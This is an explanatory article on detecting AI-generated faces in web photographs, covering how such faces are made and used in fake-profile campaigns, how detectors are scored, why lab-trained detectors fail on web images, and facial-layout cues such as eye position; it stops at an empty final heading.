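# Detecting AI-generated faces in photographs from the open web

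## What AI-generated faces are and how detectors are scored

An AI-generated face is a picture of a person, usually one who does not exist, that a computer model has made. Such pictures became easy to get in 2019, when a website began showing each visitor a new portrait, and people have since used them for fake profiles, sales pitches, spam and political campaigns. Looking closely is not a reliable way to spot them. Hany Farid, an image-forensics specialist at Berkeley who had tested people on generated faces, said in NPR's *That smiling LinkedIn profile face might be a computer-generated fake* in 2022 that the average person is "essentially at chance", and the models have improved since.

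Detectors are programs that take an image and return a score for how likely it is that a model generated it. Many separate generated faces from real photographs almost perfectly in the laboratory but do far worse on pictures from social media, profile pages and news posts.

### What counts as fake

In the strict sense, a generated face is a still image that a model produced entirely, including the background and clothing. It can show an invented person or a real one, such as a politician, but it isn't an edited photograph. In a face swap, a model replaces one person's face in a real photograph with another's, so only that part of the picture is artificial. People use "deepfake" for both, and for faked video and voices too. The word is too broad for judging detectors, because a program that finds the border of a swapped face may have nothing to find in a fully generated image.

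Real photographs that someone has retouched or enhanced with AI are harder to classify. Microsoft's image model can remove motion blur from a picture without changing the rest, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*. If someone used it to fix a blurry holiday photo for a profile picture, the result would still be a photograph of a real person, but some of the pixels in the face would come from a generative model. A platform looking for invented people would want a detector to let this picture through, while a photo editor checking for alterations would probably want it flagged.

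Other tools go further and put a real person's face in an invented scene. The model described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) takes a user's own photograph as a reference and places the same recognisable person in a new setting or style. One suggested use is a portrait of yourself in the 1980s. No natural rule settles whether such a picture counts as an AI-generated face, so whoever assembles a set of test images has to choose one, and a detector's measured error rate depends partly on that choice.

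### How a model makes a face

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained together. An image-making network turns a list of random numbers into a picture. A checking network receives a mixture of photographs and generated pictures, and estimates whether each one is real. After every batch, the training procedure adjusts the checking network to make fewer mistakes and the image-making network to make the checking network's mistakes more frequent. The output is shapeless colour at first, but after millions of pictures it becomes faces, and the engineers can discard the checking network. The image-making network can then turn each new list of random numbers into a new face in a single pass. The GAN behind most fake profile faces since 2019 is StyleGAN, from the chipmaker Nvidia. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues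 (2024) point to signs that most generated profile pictures on Twitter came from one website that runs StyleGAN, thispersondoesnotexist.com. The version on that site learned only from portraits, so it makes only portraits. Visitors cannot specify what the face should look like, but they can refresh the page to get a new one.

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a real photograph and has a neural network estimate what was added. It repeats this over an enormous number of pictures, with noise that ranges from faint speckle to pure static. To make a new picture, the program starts from static, has the network estimate the noise, subtracts part of it and repeats, often for dozens of steps, until a clean image remains. A text prompt, converted into numbers, steers the estimate at each step toward an image that fits the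 description, such as a tired nurse of about fifty in a hospital corridor. General-purpose diffusion models learn from pictures of many subjects, so the faces they generate need not be head-on portraits and can appear with hands, a crowd or a street.

The generators in common use in late 2026 are mostly general image tools that large companies run. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published in November, reports a weekly total of 4 billion images across the company's products, counting all images and not only faces. The faster of its two new models for developers can produce a low-quality image in six seconds. Google announced version 2 of its Nano Banana models in February (Raisinghani, *Nano Banana 2*, 2026), and version 2.1 followed in October (Softonic, *Imágenes en 4K a mitad de precio*). ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered the image ranking of Arena, a site where people vote blind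 between outputs, at eleventh place in the last week of November, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 and Grok Imagine all appear on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*.

FLUX.2 also belongs on the list. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) included it in a comparison in which thirteen production professionals rated pictures for a stock-image company. They ranked OpenAI's GPT Image 2 above real photographs overall, though it had no statistically clear lead over them in direct comparisons. The test covered commercial images in general, so it is only indirect evidence about faces.

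Not all of these tools are known to be diffusion models. OpenAI declined to say how its Images 2.0 works, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. It could be a diffusion model, an autoregressive model, or some hybrid. An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it. Someone building a detector for current fakes may therefore not know how those fakes were made.

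### Where the faces turn up

Fake profiles are the best-documented use of AI-generated faces. In December 2019 Facebook removed 610 accounts, 89 Pages, 156 Groups and 72 Instagram accounts that promoted The BL, a US media company. Gleicher (2019), Facebook's head of security policy, wrote in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US* that some of the accounts had generated profile pictures and posed as Americans to join Groups and post The BL's material there. About 55 million accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and the network spent just under $9.5 million on advertising. Facebook linked the network to Epoch Media Group, another US media organisation, and to people in Vietnam working on its behalf. Nimmo, Eib and colleagues (2019) called it the "Fake Face Swarm" in *#OperationFFS*, published by the research firm Graphika.

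Generated faces are probably attractive for this sort of work because a reverse image search can't find an original, as it can for a stolen photograph. Ricker and colleagues think this explains why such faces spread after 2019. Gleicher wrote that Facebook acted on the accounts' behaviour, meaning their coordination and false identities. The case is therefore good evidence that campaigns use generated faces, but it isn't evidence that a detector would have caught this one.

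A year later Facebook took down an Argentine network of 663 Facebook accounts and 388 Instagram profiles that supported the Kirchnerist movement. Some used AI-generated portraits and others used stock photographs, according to DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets using AI-generated faces in Argentina* (2021).

Many other uses of generated faces are more mundane. In 2022 two Stanford researchers found over 1,000 LinkedIn profiles with what looked like GAN faces. NPR traced many of them to sales work, in which an invented employee sent the first message and a real salesperson took over if anyone replied. One firm rented out an "AI-generated avatar" for $300 a month. NPR found nothing illegal in this. Other accounts with generated faces had posed as independent news outlets while spreading pro-Kremlin propaganda. On Twitter in 2023, Ricker and colleagues found clusters of accounts with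 generated faces posting nearly identical text about giveaways, cryptocurrency and pornography, and others arguing about the war in Ukraine.

### From the generator to the viewer

Almost nobody on the web sees the file that the generator wrote. Between the two, some or all of the following happens.

- Someone crops the picture, or zooms in on the face while uploading it, and the site may trim it again to fit a small square.
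- The platform resizes it, so that each new pixel is a blend of several old ones, or an interpolation between them.
- The platform recompresses it, usually as JPEG, which saves space by rounding off fine detail.
- The metadata disappear. These are the notes a file carries about itself, such as the camera model or the date. OpenAI adds C2PA metadata, a signed record of where a file came from, to the images its tools make, but a site that discards metadata on upload discards that record too. OpenAI also adds an invisible watermark, which sits in the pixels and so does not vanish along with the notes.
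- A viewer takes a screenshot. This creates a new file from whatever the screen displayed, at the screen's resolution, perhaps with a strip of the app's buttons along the edge.

None of these steps requires any intent to hide anything, and they can accumulate. A portrait can go from a generator to a profile page, then into a screenshot, then into a news post, with resizing and compression at each upload. Researchers can reproduce part of this path. Ricker and colleagues uploaded 10,000 generated faces and 10,000 real ones to Twitter, set each as a profile picture, and downloaded it again. They also made a smaller set by zooming in during the upload, as an ordinary user might. Each downloaded image therefore has a known source picture and one known pass through a single platform.

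A picture "in the wild" is one collected from a place where it circulates. The collector does not know where it originated or which of the steps above it has been through, how often, or in what order.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector's score usually lies between 0 and 1, with higher values for images that look more like the generated ones in its training set. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the picture is fake only if someone has checked the detector's scores against images known to be real or generated. Otherwise, it means only that the picture scored higher than one at 0.7. To classify images, the user picks a threshold and labels everything above it as generated.

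Take ten invented images, three of them generated and seven real, and two possible thresholds.

| Image | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | generated | 0.95 | flagged | flagged |
| B | real | 0.81 | – | flagged |
| C | generated | 0.72 | – | flagged |
| D | real | 0.55 | – | flagged |
| E | generated | 0.46 | – | flagged |
| F | real | 0.38 | – | – |
| G | real | 0.30 | – | – |
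| H | real | 0.21 | – | – |
| I | real | 0.12 | – | – |
| J | real | 0.05 | – | – |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of generated images that the detector flags. At a threshold of 0.85, it is one in three, or 33%. The false positive rate is the share of real photographs that the detector wrongly flags. Here it is zero out of seven, but so small a sample is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on millions of photographs. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 leaves the scores unchanged but reduces missed fakes and increases false positives. The detector now flags all three generated images, for a true positive rate of 100%, but it also flags real photographs B and D, which raises the false positive rate to two in seven, or 29%.

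Precision is the share of flagged images that are generated. It is 100% at the high threshold, where A is the only image flagged, and three in five, or 60%, at the low one. The other 40% is the false discovery rate, the share of flagged images that are real. People often confuse it with the false positive rate, which is the share of real images that are flagged. Of these measures, only precision and the false discovery rate depend on how common generated faces are among the images tested. Ricker and colleagues found that about one in 2,000 Twitter profile pictures was generated. At that rate, the low threshold would flag hundreds of real faces for every generated one.

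Plain accuracy, the share of all ten images that the detector gets right, is 80% at both thresholds, even though the two errors are missed fakes at 0.85 and wrongly flagged photographs at 0.40. A program that called every image real would score 70% on this table without detecting any fakes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on generated images and the accuracy on real ones. By this measure, that program gets (0 + 100) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing. The detector gets (33 + 100) / 2, about 67%, at the high threshold and (100 + 71) / 2, about 86%, at the low one.

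Unlike these figures, AUC doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Equivalently, AUC is the chance that a random generated image scores higher than a random real one. The table contains 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one generated and one real image. A outscores all seven real images, C outscores six and E outscores five, so the AUC is 18/21, or about 0.86. A detector that ranks perfectly has an AUC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5.

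Because AUC depends only on the ranking, it can stay high even when a detector stops working at its set threshold. Suppose some change in the images halves every score in the table. The order is the same, so the AUC is still 0.86, but A now scores 0.475 and the threshold of 0.85 flags no images. A new threshold could restore the old performance, but someone running the detector on strangers' uploads might not find out that the scores had shifted.

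Finding this out requires true labels, as does every measure above. The ten images in the table have them. The 14,989,385 profile pictures that Ricker and colleagues collected from Twitter in March 2023 did not, so the researchers had to estimate their error rates by labelling images by hand. Because people can mistake generated faces for real ones, they also used software to help with the labelling.

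## Why detectors trained in the laboratory fail on web photographs

A detector is trained on real and generated images, and it can use any difference between the two sets to tell them apart. That difference may not be present in photographs on a profile page. A new generator may have made the face, the website may have changed the file, or the real photographs may look unlike those in the training set. Each of these problems lowers the detector's accuracy, but they need different fixes.

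### Unseen generators

Many GANs build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers several times, which can leave a faint repeating pattern in the pixels. Other kinds of generators leave different traces. A detector trained on one generator learns that generator's trace, so its performance on another depends on how similar the two generators' traces are.

In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary image classifier to distinguish 360,000 images made by ProGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN, from as many photographs. They then tested it on ten other models. They measured average precision, which, like AUC, depends only on how the detector ranks the images. On a balanced test, guessing scores about 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The detector scored 96.3 on StyleGAN but only 72.2 on BigGAN and 67.0 on GauGAN,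 whose designs differ more from ProGAN's. When the researchers randomly blurred and compressed training images, the scores rose to 88.2 on BigGAN and 98.1 on GauGAN, but the score on face swaps fell from 98.2 to 66.3, for reasons they could not determine. Apart from the face swaps, most test images did not show faces.

Wang and colleagues expected such detectors to work on future generators that used "similar underlying building blocks", but diffusion models were different enough that the detectors did not generalize well to them.

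The problem also occurs with wholly generated faces. Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-based Decision Modeling for Synthetic Face Detection with Uncertainty-driven Active Learning*, retrained several older detectors on faces from StyleGAN and from ADM, an early diffusion model. Of these, the 2019 detector then recognised nearly every face from those two generators, but only 36.4% of the faces from StyleGAN2, 18.1% from LDM (the design behind Stable Diffusion) and 1.4% from VQGAN. The researchers had it label each face as real, GAN or diffusion, so some of these errors may be GAN faces it labelled as diffusion. Their own detector recognised at least 86% of the faces from each of these generators, but its accuracy on FLUX.2 was only 64.9%.

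Detectors also lose accuracy on images from other current generators, although the drop can be much smaller. Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026), in *GenSyn10*, tested classifiers on images from FLUX.2, HunyuanImage 3.0 and Qwen-Image. Accuracy was 97% to 99.9% on generators included in the training set and 79% to 96% on one left out. The images were 32-by-32-pixel pictures of everyday objects, so the results are weak evidence of how large the drop would be for portraits.

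A new test set usually changes both the people shown and the generator used, so either could explain a detector's errors. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) separates these effects in talking-head videos by keeping the demographic mix the same for every generator. Detectors trained on one generator still did much worse on the seven others, which is good evidence that the generator matters, at least in video.

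Training on face swaps does not prepare a detector well for generated faces. *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection* (2025) used face swaps from one early method for training and images from 13 diffusion models for testing. The test images included generated faces as well as swaps and edits. Most of the pretrained image models it compared had overfitted to the old swaps and failed on the newer images.

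Retraining detectors on diffusion images does not restore their accuracy on GAN images, or even transfer reliably to other diffusion models, according to the survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025). In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) think that part of the problem is how researchers sample existing generators. Researchers usually collect images with fixed prompts and default settings, which cover a small part of what a generator can make. To test this explanation, the team tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce images that their detector mistook for photographs, then trained the detector on those images. Balanced accuracy rose by an average of 14.6 points across seven benchmarks of mixed images, without a second generator in the training set. Some errors that seem to be caused by unseen generators are therefore probably caused by training on too narrow a range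 of images from a generator already in use.

Detectors can transfer quite well in the laboratory. *Generalizable Deepfake Detection Based on Forgery-aware Layer Masking and Multi-artifact Subspace Decomposition* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.946 on five sets of wholly generated faces, from both GANs and diffusion models. Web images are harder. In *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), most of the earlier detectors correctly classified 46% to 75% of mixed in-the-wild images.

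If a detector's true positive rate is high for some generators and close to zero for others, while its accuracy on real photographs stays the same, it has probably learned to recognise particular generators. A tester can check for this by calculating the true positive rate separately for each generator.

### A one-sided rule

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) examines how the ProGAN-trained detector fails by measuring its accuracy on real photographs and generated images separately.

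| Test generator | Type | Real photographs right | Generated images right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.6% | 62.9% | 80.8% |
| GauGAN | GAN | 99.4% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| LDM | diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% | 51.3% |
| Guided diffusion | diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% | 51.9% |
| DALL-E mini | autoregressive | 99.6% | 4.9% | 52.3% |

The averages near 50% come from a detector that was calling nearly everything real.

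Ojha and colleagues argue that training only requires the detector to separate real photographs from ProGAN images. Once the detector has found ProGAN's trace, its training error is close to zero, and learning what photographs have in common would reduce it very little. The detector therefore labels an image as generated if it has ProGAN's trace and as real otherwise, which makes the real class what they call a "sink". Diffusion images have different traces, so the detector labels them as real.

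In a plot of the detector's internal features, ProGAN's images formed one tight cluster, while diffusion images and both sets of photographs mixed together in another. Plots like this reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and can mislead, so the accuracy table is stronger evidence. When the fine detail of 2,000 images from each source was averaged, some GANs showed a clear repeating pattern that was missing from both diffusion images and photographs.

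Training CLIP, a larger pretrained image model, end to end on the same task gave slightly worse results. Training a network on diffusion images instead did not help either, as its mean average precision on GAN images was only 60. Leaving CLIP's features unchanged and training only a simple classifier on top did improve results. Detectors have improved a lot since then. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports 97.3% average accuracy on the benchmark from the 2023 work, still with ProGAN as the only generator in training. The one-sided rule thus results from a common training method, and researchers can train detectors that avoid it.

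A detector with this fault labels a photograph "generated" when it finds a kind of trace that was in its training data. It labels every other photograph "real", so that label is very weak evidence that a camera took the picture.

### Training shortcuts

Suppose every real photograph in a training set is a JPEG and every generated image is a PNG, a format that loses no detail. JPEG compression discards detail separately in each block of 8 × 8 pixels, which leaves faint but regular marks. A detector can then classify the training set perfectly by labeling every image with these marks as real, without learning anything about generators. The same rule works perfectly on a test set from the same collection.

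A detector may have learned to associate JPEG compression marks with real photographs. When someone uploads a fake to a website that saves it as a JPEG, the compression adds those marks and the detector classifies the fake as real. The same detector may flag a genuine photograph exported as a PNG straight from the camera's raw file, because the photograph lacks those marks.

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found a mismatch in file format in GenImage, a large benchmark of mixed subjects with images from eight generators. Its photographs are JPEGs, mostly with a quality factor of 96, while its generated images are PNGs. Several other collections had the same problem, including those of Wang and colleagues and of Ojha and colleagues.

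Standard classifiers were trained on GenImage and tested on compressed images to see whether they used the difference. At a quality factor of 95, which is very light compression, their average accuracy was 53.9%. Nearly all the images they flagged were still generated, but they mistook far more generated images for real ones.

Compression might make detectors classify generated faces as real either by adding JPEG marks or by erasing the generators' traces. To separate these effects, Grommelt and colleagues tested a detector trained on Midjourney images on real faces, which have no generator's traces to erase. They used uncompressed portraits from FFHQ, the face collection that Nvidia published with StyleGAN. The detector classified 80.5% of them as real. After compression at quality 95, that share rose to 94.8%. It was 98.9% at quality 90 and 100% at quality 60. The people and the size of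 the pictures had not changed, so the detector must have been treating compression as a sign that an image is real.

Retraining the classifiers with every image at quality 96 raised average accuracy on test images at quality 95 by about 13 points, from 53.9% to 67.2%. At quality 60, accuracy rose by less than 5 points, to 55.1%. The shortcut seems to explain much of the accuracy lost to light compression, while heavy compression probably also destroys genuine traces of AI generation.

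The compression shortcut can't explain the one-sided results in the table above, because the generated images in that test were PNGs, and a detector that relied on JPEG marks would have flagged them as generated.

Detectors can also use image size as a shortcut. Each GenImage generator makes square images of one fixed size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels on a side, while most of the real photographs measure around 450 pixels. The classifier first resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, and a photograph that shrinks by half carries different resampling marks from a generated image that hardly shrinks. When Grommelt and colleagues sorted real photographs by size, detectors tended to do worst on those closest in size to the generated images from training. For instance, the detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images classified most photographs correctly, except very small ones.

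Training on real and generated images that matched in both compression and size raised average accuracy across generators from 71.7% to 82.7% for one network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. However, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion got about 7 points worse on Wukong, a generator with the same output size. Their earlier success on Wukong had depended partly on image size.

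Randomly compressing images during training makes a detector less likely to rely on differences in JPEG compression, but doesn't fully prevent it. Photographs that were already JPEGs are then compressed twice and generated PNGs only once, and the detector can learn that difference instead of signs of generation. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) points out that a detector can also rely on subject matter if the real and generated images show different things. Training on real and generated images with matching compression histories and subject matter addresses both problems.

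### Real faces unlike those on the web

Many detectors of AI-generated faces are trained on real faces from FFHQ or CelebA-HQ, a similar collection of celebrity photographs. These are sharp portraits, 1,024 pixels on a side, and software has rotated and cropped each one so that the eyes and mouth fall in about the same place. Faces on the web are often small or in profile. Some are partly hidden by sunglasses or a phone, and others have skin smoothed by a beauty filter. If the only smooth skin in the training set was on generated faces, the detector may well label a filtered photograph of a real person as generated.

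The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other causes discussed so far. *Model Discrepancy Learning* (2025) comes close to testing it. It ran detectors trained on Asian faces, without retraining, on faces that were nearly all Western, and every older detector fell below 50% accuracy. But the generated faces also came from a new source, so either change could have caused the drop.

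*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) compared detectors on several sets of photographs of mixed subjects and found that, for most detectors, the best threshold depended on which photographs were in the test. That fits the idea that real images can shift a detector's scores as much as generated ones can. But each set of photographs came with its own generated images, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two effects either.

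A clean test would keep the generated faces fixed, change only the real ones, and compare false positive rates at the same threshold. Laboratory results often can't show whether a detector misclassifies real faces from new sources. The 2019 detector in Jiang and colleagues' test correctly classified 99.5% of real faces, but those faces came from FFHQ, as did the real faces in its training set. On web photographs, the problem would show up as clusters of false positives, for example among filtered selfies.

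### Shrinking large images

Detectors usually take an input of fixed size, often 224 × 224 pixels. Shrinking a 1,024 × 1,024 face to that size reduces about a million pixels to about 50,000, so each new pixel is a blend of roughly 21 old ones. This blending can average out traces that consist of tiny differences between neighbouring pixels before the picture reaches the detector.

*Towards Universal GAN Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Gragnaniello and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that reduces the image's resolution less inside the network. Cropping a photograph at full resolution avoids shrinking it, but a 224-pixel square covers only about 5% of a 1,024-pixel portrait and may contain mostly background.

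A detector's performance can depend on which part of an image is cropped. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared crops from the centre with crops from richly textured areas, on a mixed set of images that included social media posts. The textured crops raised average AUC from 0.79 to 0.89 for one detector and from 0.91 to 0.95 for another. A third, which looks for one specific kind of trace, did slightly worse with them. The comparison does not measure how much shrinking an image harms detection.

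The loss from shrinking images is easy to measure by running the same large files through the detector twice, once shrunk and once in full-resolution pieces. If the pieces score much higher than the shrunk versions for generated faces but not for real ones, shrinking is removing the signal. The test is less useful for small profile pictures because the platform has already shrunk them.

### A shifted threshold or a lost signal

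Any of these causes can lower accuracy by making the scores of generated and real faces overlap, or by shifting the scores so that the threshold no longer separates them. As an example of the second, suppose that a detector gives a new generator's faces scores from 0.40 to 0.48 and real photographs scores from 0.10 to 0.30. Every generated face scores higher than every real one, so AUC is 1.0. But with the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags nothing, and its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%. Moving the threshold to 0.35 raises accuracy to 100%.

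Now suppose the generated faces also score between 0.10 and 0.30, with the same distribution as the photographs. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is again 50%, but AUC is now 0.5. No threshold will help, because the scores no longer distinguish generated faces from photographs.

Detectors can fail on wholly generated faces because their threshold is misplaced or because they cannot rank generated faces above real ones. In Jiang and colleagues' results, the 2019 detector recognised only 36.4% of StyleGAN2 faces, but its average precision on them was 92.6. It still ranked most of them above real faces, so the problem was mostly its threshold. On VQGAN faces, it recognised 1.4% with an average precision of 45.7, which is no better than guessing.

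Ojha and colleagues tested how much of the ProGAN-trained detector's failure was due to its threshold. For each test set of real and generated images, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on that same set. This raised accuracy from 69.2% to 93.1% on StyleGAN, but only from 51.3% to 63.2% on LDM. They concluded that a bad threshold was not the main problem, and that the detector had no usable evidence when the traces it had learned were absent.

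Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, are more optimistic. They work with the detector's raw output f(x), before its conversion to a score between 0 and 1. In training, zero is the natural dividing line: above it, "generated" is the likelier answer. With a new generator, the best rule is instead to call an image generated when

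f(x) + log [P_new(x | generated) / P_train(x | generated)] + c > 0

The middle term compares how likely this image is among the new fakes with how likely it was among the training fakes. The constant c corrects for a change in how common fakes are. Moving the threshold corrects the error completely if the middle term is about the same for every new fake, since the term is then another constant, but no single threshold can correct it completely if the term varies from image to image. The derivation also assumes that real photographs look much the same in training and in use.

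They estimated the correction from 100 images of each target set, with and without labels, and applied it to nine existing detectors. On a set of StyleGAN faces, it raised the accuracy of Effort, a 2025 detector, from 70.3% to 93.1% with labels and to 82.2% without. The 2019 detector's accuracy rose 16 points on mixed images from Midjourney, but only from 51.3% to 51.7% on those from DALL-E 2. So the two groups of researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. How much the correction helps depends on the generator and the detector, and a tester has to measure it.

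Recalibration without labels can also make a detector less accurate. The method looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores, one for each class, and puts the threshold between them. If the scores no longer separate real images from generated ones, there may be only one peak. A frequency-based detector from 2020 had an accuracy of 49.9% on images from a diffusion model called VQDM, and the unlabelled correction lowered it to 34.9%.

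The problem is worse in real traffic, where generated faces are rare. At the rate of one generated face per 2,000 Twitter profile pictures, a random sample of 100 has only about a 5% chance of containing any, so the scores would usually have no second hump. A website also receives images from many generators, and each may shift the scores by a different amount. A threshold low enough to detect images from the generator with the smallest shift may also flag many photographs of real people. If the website's photographs differ from those in training, the assumption about real images fails as well.

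Published accuracy figures can hide a shift in the threshold that best separates real from generated images. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), for example, computes accuracy at the best threshold for its test images and warns that the figure depends heavily on this choice. Someone who runs such a detector on new uploads has no labelled test set for choosing that threshold.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
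|---|---|---|
| The detector catches nearly all images from some generators and almost none from others | Unseen generator | Split the true positive rate by generator, and keep at least one generator out of training |
| Nearly all real photographs are right and nearly all new fakes are missed | One-sided rule | Report accuracy on real and generated images separately |
| Very light JPEG compression turns "generated" into "real" | Compression shortcut | Compress uncompressed real photographs and see whether their scores fall |
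| The detector transfers best between generators with the same output size | Size shortcut | Sort real photographs by size and compare false positive rates |
| False positives bunch among small, filtered or partly hidden faces | Unrepresentative real faces | Keep the generated faces fixed and swap only the real ones |
| The detector misses large generated faces but catches pieces of them | Shrinking to the input size | Run the same files shrunk and in full-resolution crops |
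| AUC is high but balanced accuracy is near 50% | Shifted threshold | Choose a new threshold on some labelled web images and test it on others |
| AUC is near 0.5 | Lost signal | Try the best possible threshold; if accuracy stays low, retrain or change the detector |

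## Looking for cues in the face

Faces have a fixed layout. The eyes are level, the pupils are round, and both eyes reflect the same surroundings. A detector that only judges faces can check whether a picture breaks these rules or follows one of them too exactly.

### Eyes in the same place

StyleGAN puts the eyes at nearly the same two points in every picture because it was trained on FFHQ's portraits, which are all aligned that way. The checking network received only real faces with this alignment, so it could easily reject a generated face with eyes anywhere else. In *Photo forensics for AI-generated faces*, Farid shows the consistent eye placement by averaging 400 StyleGAN2 faces and, separately, 400 profile photos of his LinkedIn contacts. The real photos blur into a nondescript shape, while the average generated face has almost perfectly sharp eyes. StyleGAN pictures also tend to show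 a person from the neck up, while real profile photos usually include the shoulders and some of the upper body.

People who see many of these faces can learn to recognise the layout. DiResta, one of the two Stanford researchers behind the LinkedIn investigation, became suspicious of a stranger's message partly because of the position of the facial features in the profile picture. "If you've seen these enough times, you just become familiar with it," DiResta told NPR.

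For *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) collected 1,420 Twitter accounts with GAN-generated faces between November 2022 and January 2024. The largest group, 1,066 accounts, amplified posts from a common set of accounts, including Elon Musk's and Fox News's. Another 246 replied to people with faked screenshots of Musk's posts that led to scam websites, and 67 posted text from ChatGPT. The paper also describes a six-step method for finding more such accounts.

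1. A face-recognition program finds the faces in a profile picture and marks points around the eyes. If it finds no face, or more than one, the picture gets the maximum distance of 1.
2. The program averages the points around each eye to find its centre, then divides by the picture's width and height. The coordinates now run from 0 to 1 whatever the size of the picture.
3. The researchers calculate where a GAN puts the eyes by averaging their positions in 10,000 faces from Generated.photos, a company that sells GAN portraits.
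4. The program measures how far the eyes in the profile picture, L and R, are from those reference points:

   G = (‖L − L_GAN‖ + ‖R − R_GAN‖) / 2√2

The double bars mean straight-line distance. No two points in the picture can be more than √2 apart in these coordinates, so G is always between 0 and 1. Every picture with G below 0.02 becomes a candidate. Two people then inspect each candidate for other signs of a GAN, such as a deformed ear.

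On a profile picture 400 pixels wide, a threshold of 0.02 allows the eyes to be about 11 pixels from the reference points on average. It included all 10,000 faces from Generated.photos and 99.4% of those on the 1,420 accounts. Both figures are probably too high for fake accounts in general. The Generated.photos faces supplied the reference points, and Yang and colleagues had used eye position as one sign when choosing the Twitter accounts, so a fake account with a differently cropped face was less likely to enter the collection.

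They then ran the program on the pictures of 254,275 accounts that had tweeted on 1 June 2023. It flagged 1,181 pictures, but the two annotators agreed that only 113 of them were likely to be generated. From these they estimated that at least 0.021% to 0.044% of active accounts used a GAN face, a little below Ricker and colleagues' figure of one in 2,000 (0.05%).

Some real faces match because the method measures only where the eyes are. Anyone who crops a portrait tightly and centres the face may put the eyes within a few pixels of the reference points. About 84,000 pictures in the random sample showed exactly one face, and roughly one in 70 of those matched. Nearly all FFHQ photographs should match, since StyleGAN got its alignment from them. A laboratory test that used FFHQ for its real faces would therefore make this cue look useless, even though it narrows down actual profile pictures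 quite well.

Cropping defeats the method because it moves the eyes relative to the edges of the picture. Suppose a generated face has its eyes at 38% and 62% of the width and 48% of the way down. Trimming a tenth of the picture from the left and a tenth from the bottom moves them to about 31% and 58% of the width and 53% of the way down, which gives a G of 0.055, nearly three times the threshold. The face looks the same to a visitor. Tilting the picture or stretching it heavily can also make the program miss the face.

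### The layout of the whole face

If the eyes are always in the same place, the nose, mouth and chin cannot move much either. Mundra, Aniano Porcile and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing GAN-Generated Profile Photos From Compact Embeddings*, used this wider regularity. The team, from LinkedIn and Berkeley, converted pictures to greyscale and shrank them to 128 × 128 pixels. They then used principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, to find 128 patterns that together reproduce StyleGAN faces as closely as possible:

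reconstructed face = average face + α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + α₁₂₈b₁₂₈

The patterns b₁ to b₁₂₈ are the same for every picture, and the weights α₁ to α₁₂₈ are the amounts of each pattern in a particular picture. This reduces 16,384 pixels to 128 numbers, the "compact embedding" of the title.

Because the patterns come only from StyleGAN faces, they reproduce new StyleGAN faces fairly well and most profile photos badly. Flagging every picture with a small reconstruction error caught 71.7% of StyleGAN faces, 82.9% of StyleGAN2 faces and 79.1% of StyleGAN3 faces, at a false positive rate of 1% on 100,000 real LinkedIn photos. The 128 weights were more informative than the error, and a simple classifier that used them caught 99.6% of faces from the three versions at the same false positive rate. On the same collection, the 2019 detector of Wang and colleagues caught only 9.6% of StyleGAN3 faces and wrongly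 flagged 3.3% of real photos.

The method does not work on faces from diffusion models. Mundra and colleagues also built a version with an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses pictures and restores them, and trained it on StyleGAN3. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 86.0% of StyleGAN3 faces, 68.2% of those from Generated.photos and 0.9% of those from Stable Diffusion, which is about as often as it flagged real photographs. The researchers were not surprised, because diffusion models do not rely on aligned faces as StyleGAN does.

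Cropping hurts this method too, but less than it hurts a fixed rule about eye positions. Mundra and colleagues randomly cut up to 12 pixels from each edge of the 128-pixel StyleGAN3 faces, enlarged what was left and learned a new set of patterns from the results. The reconstruction error then detected 22.7% of the faces, down from 79.1%, but a classifier trained on the weights still detected 77.9%. They point out that StyleGAN faces already fill most of the frame, so cropping them further may produce an odd-looking profile picture.

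### Symmetry, reflections and pupils

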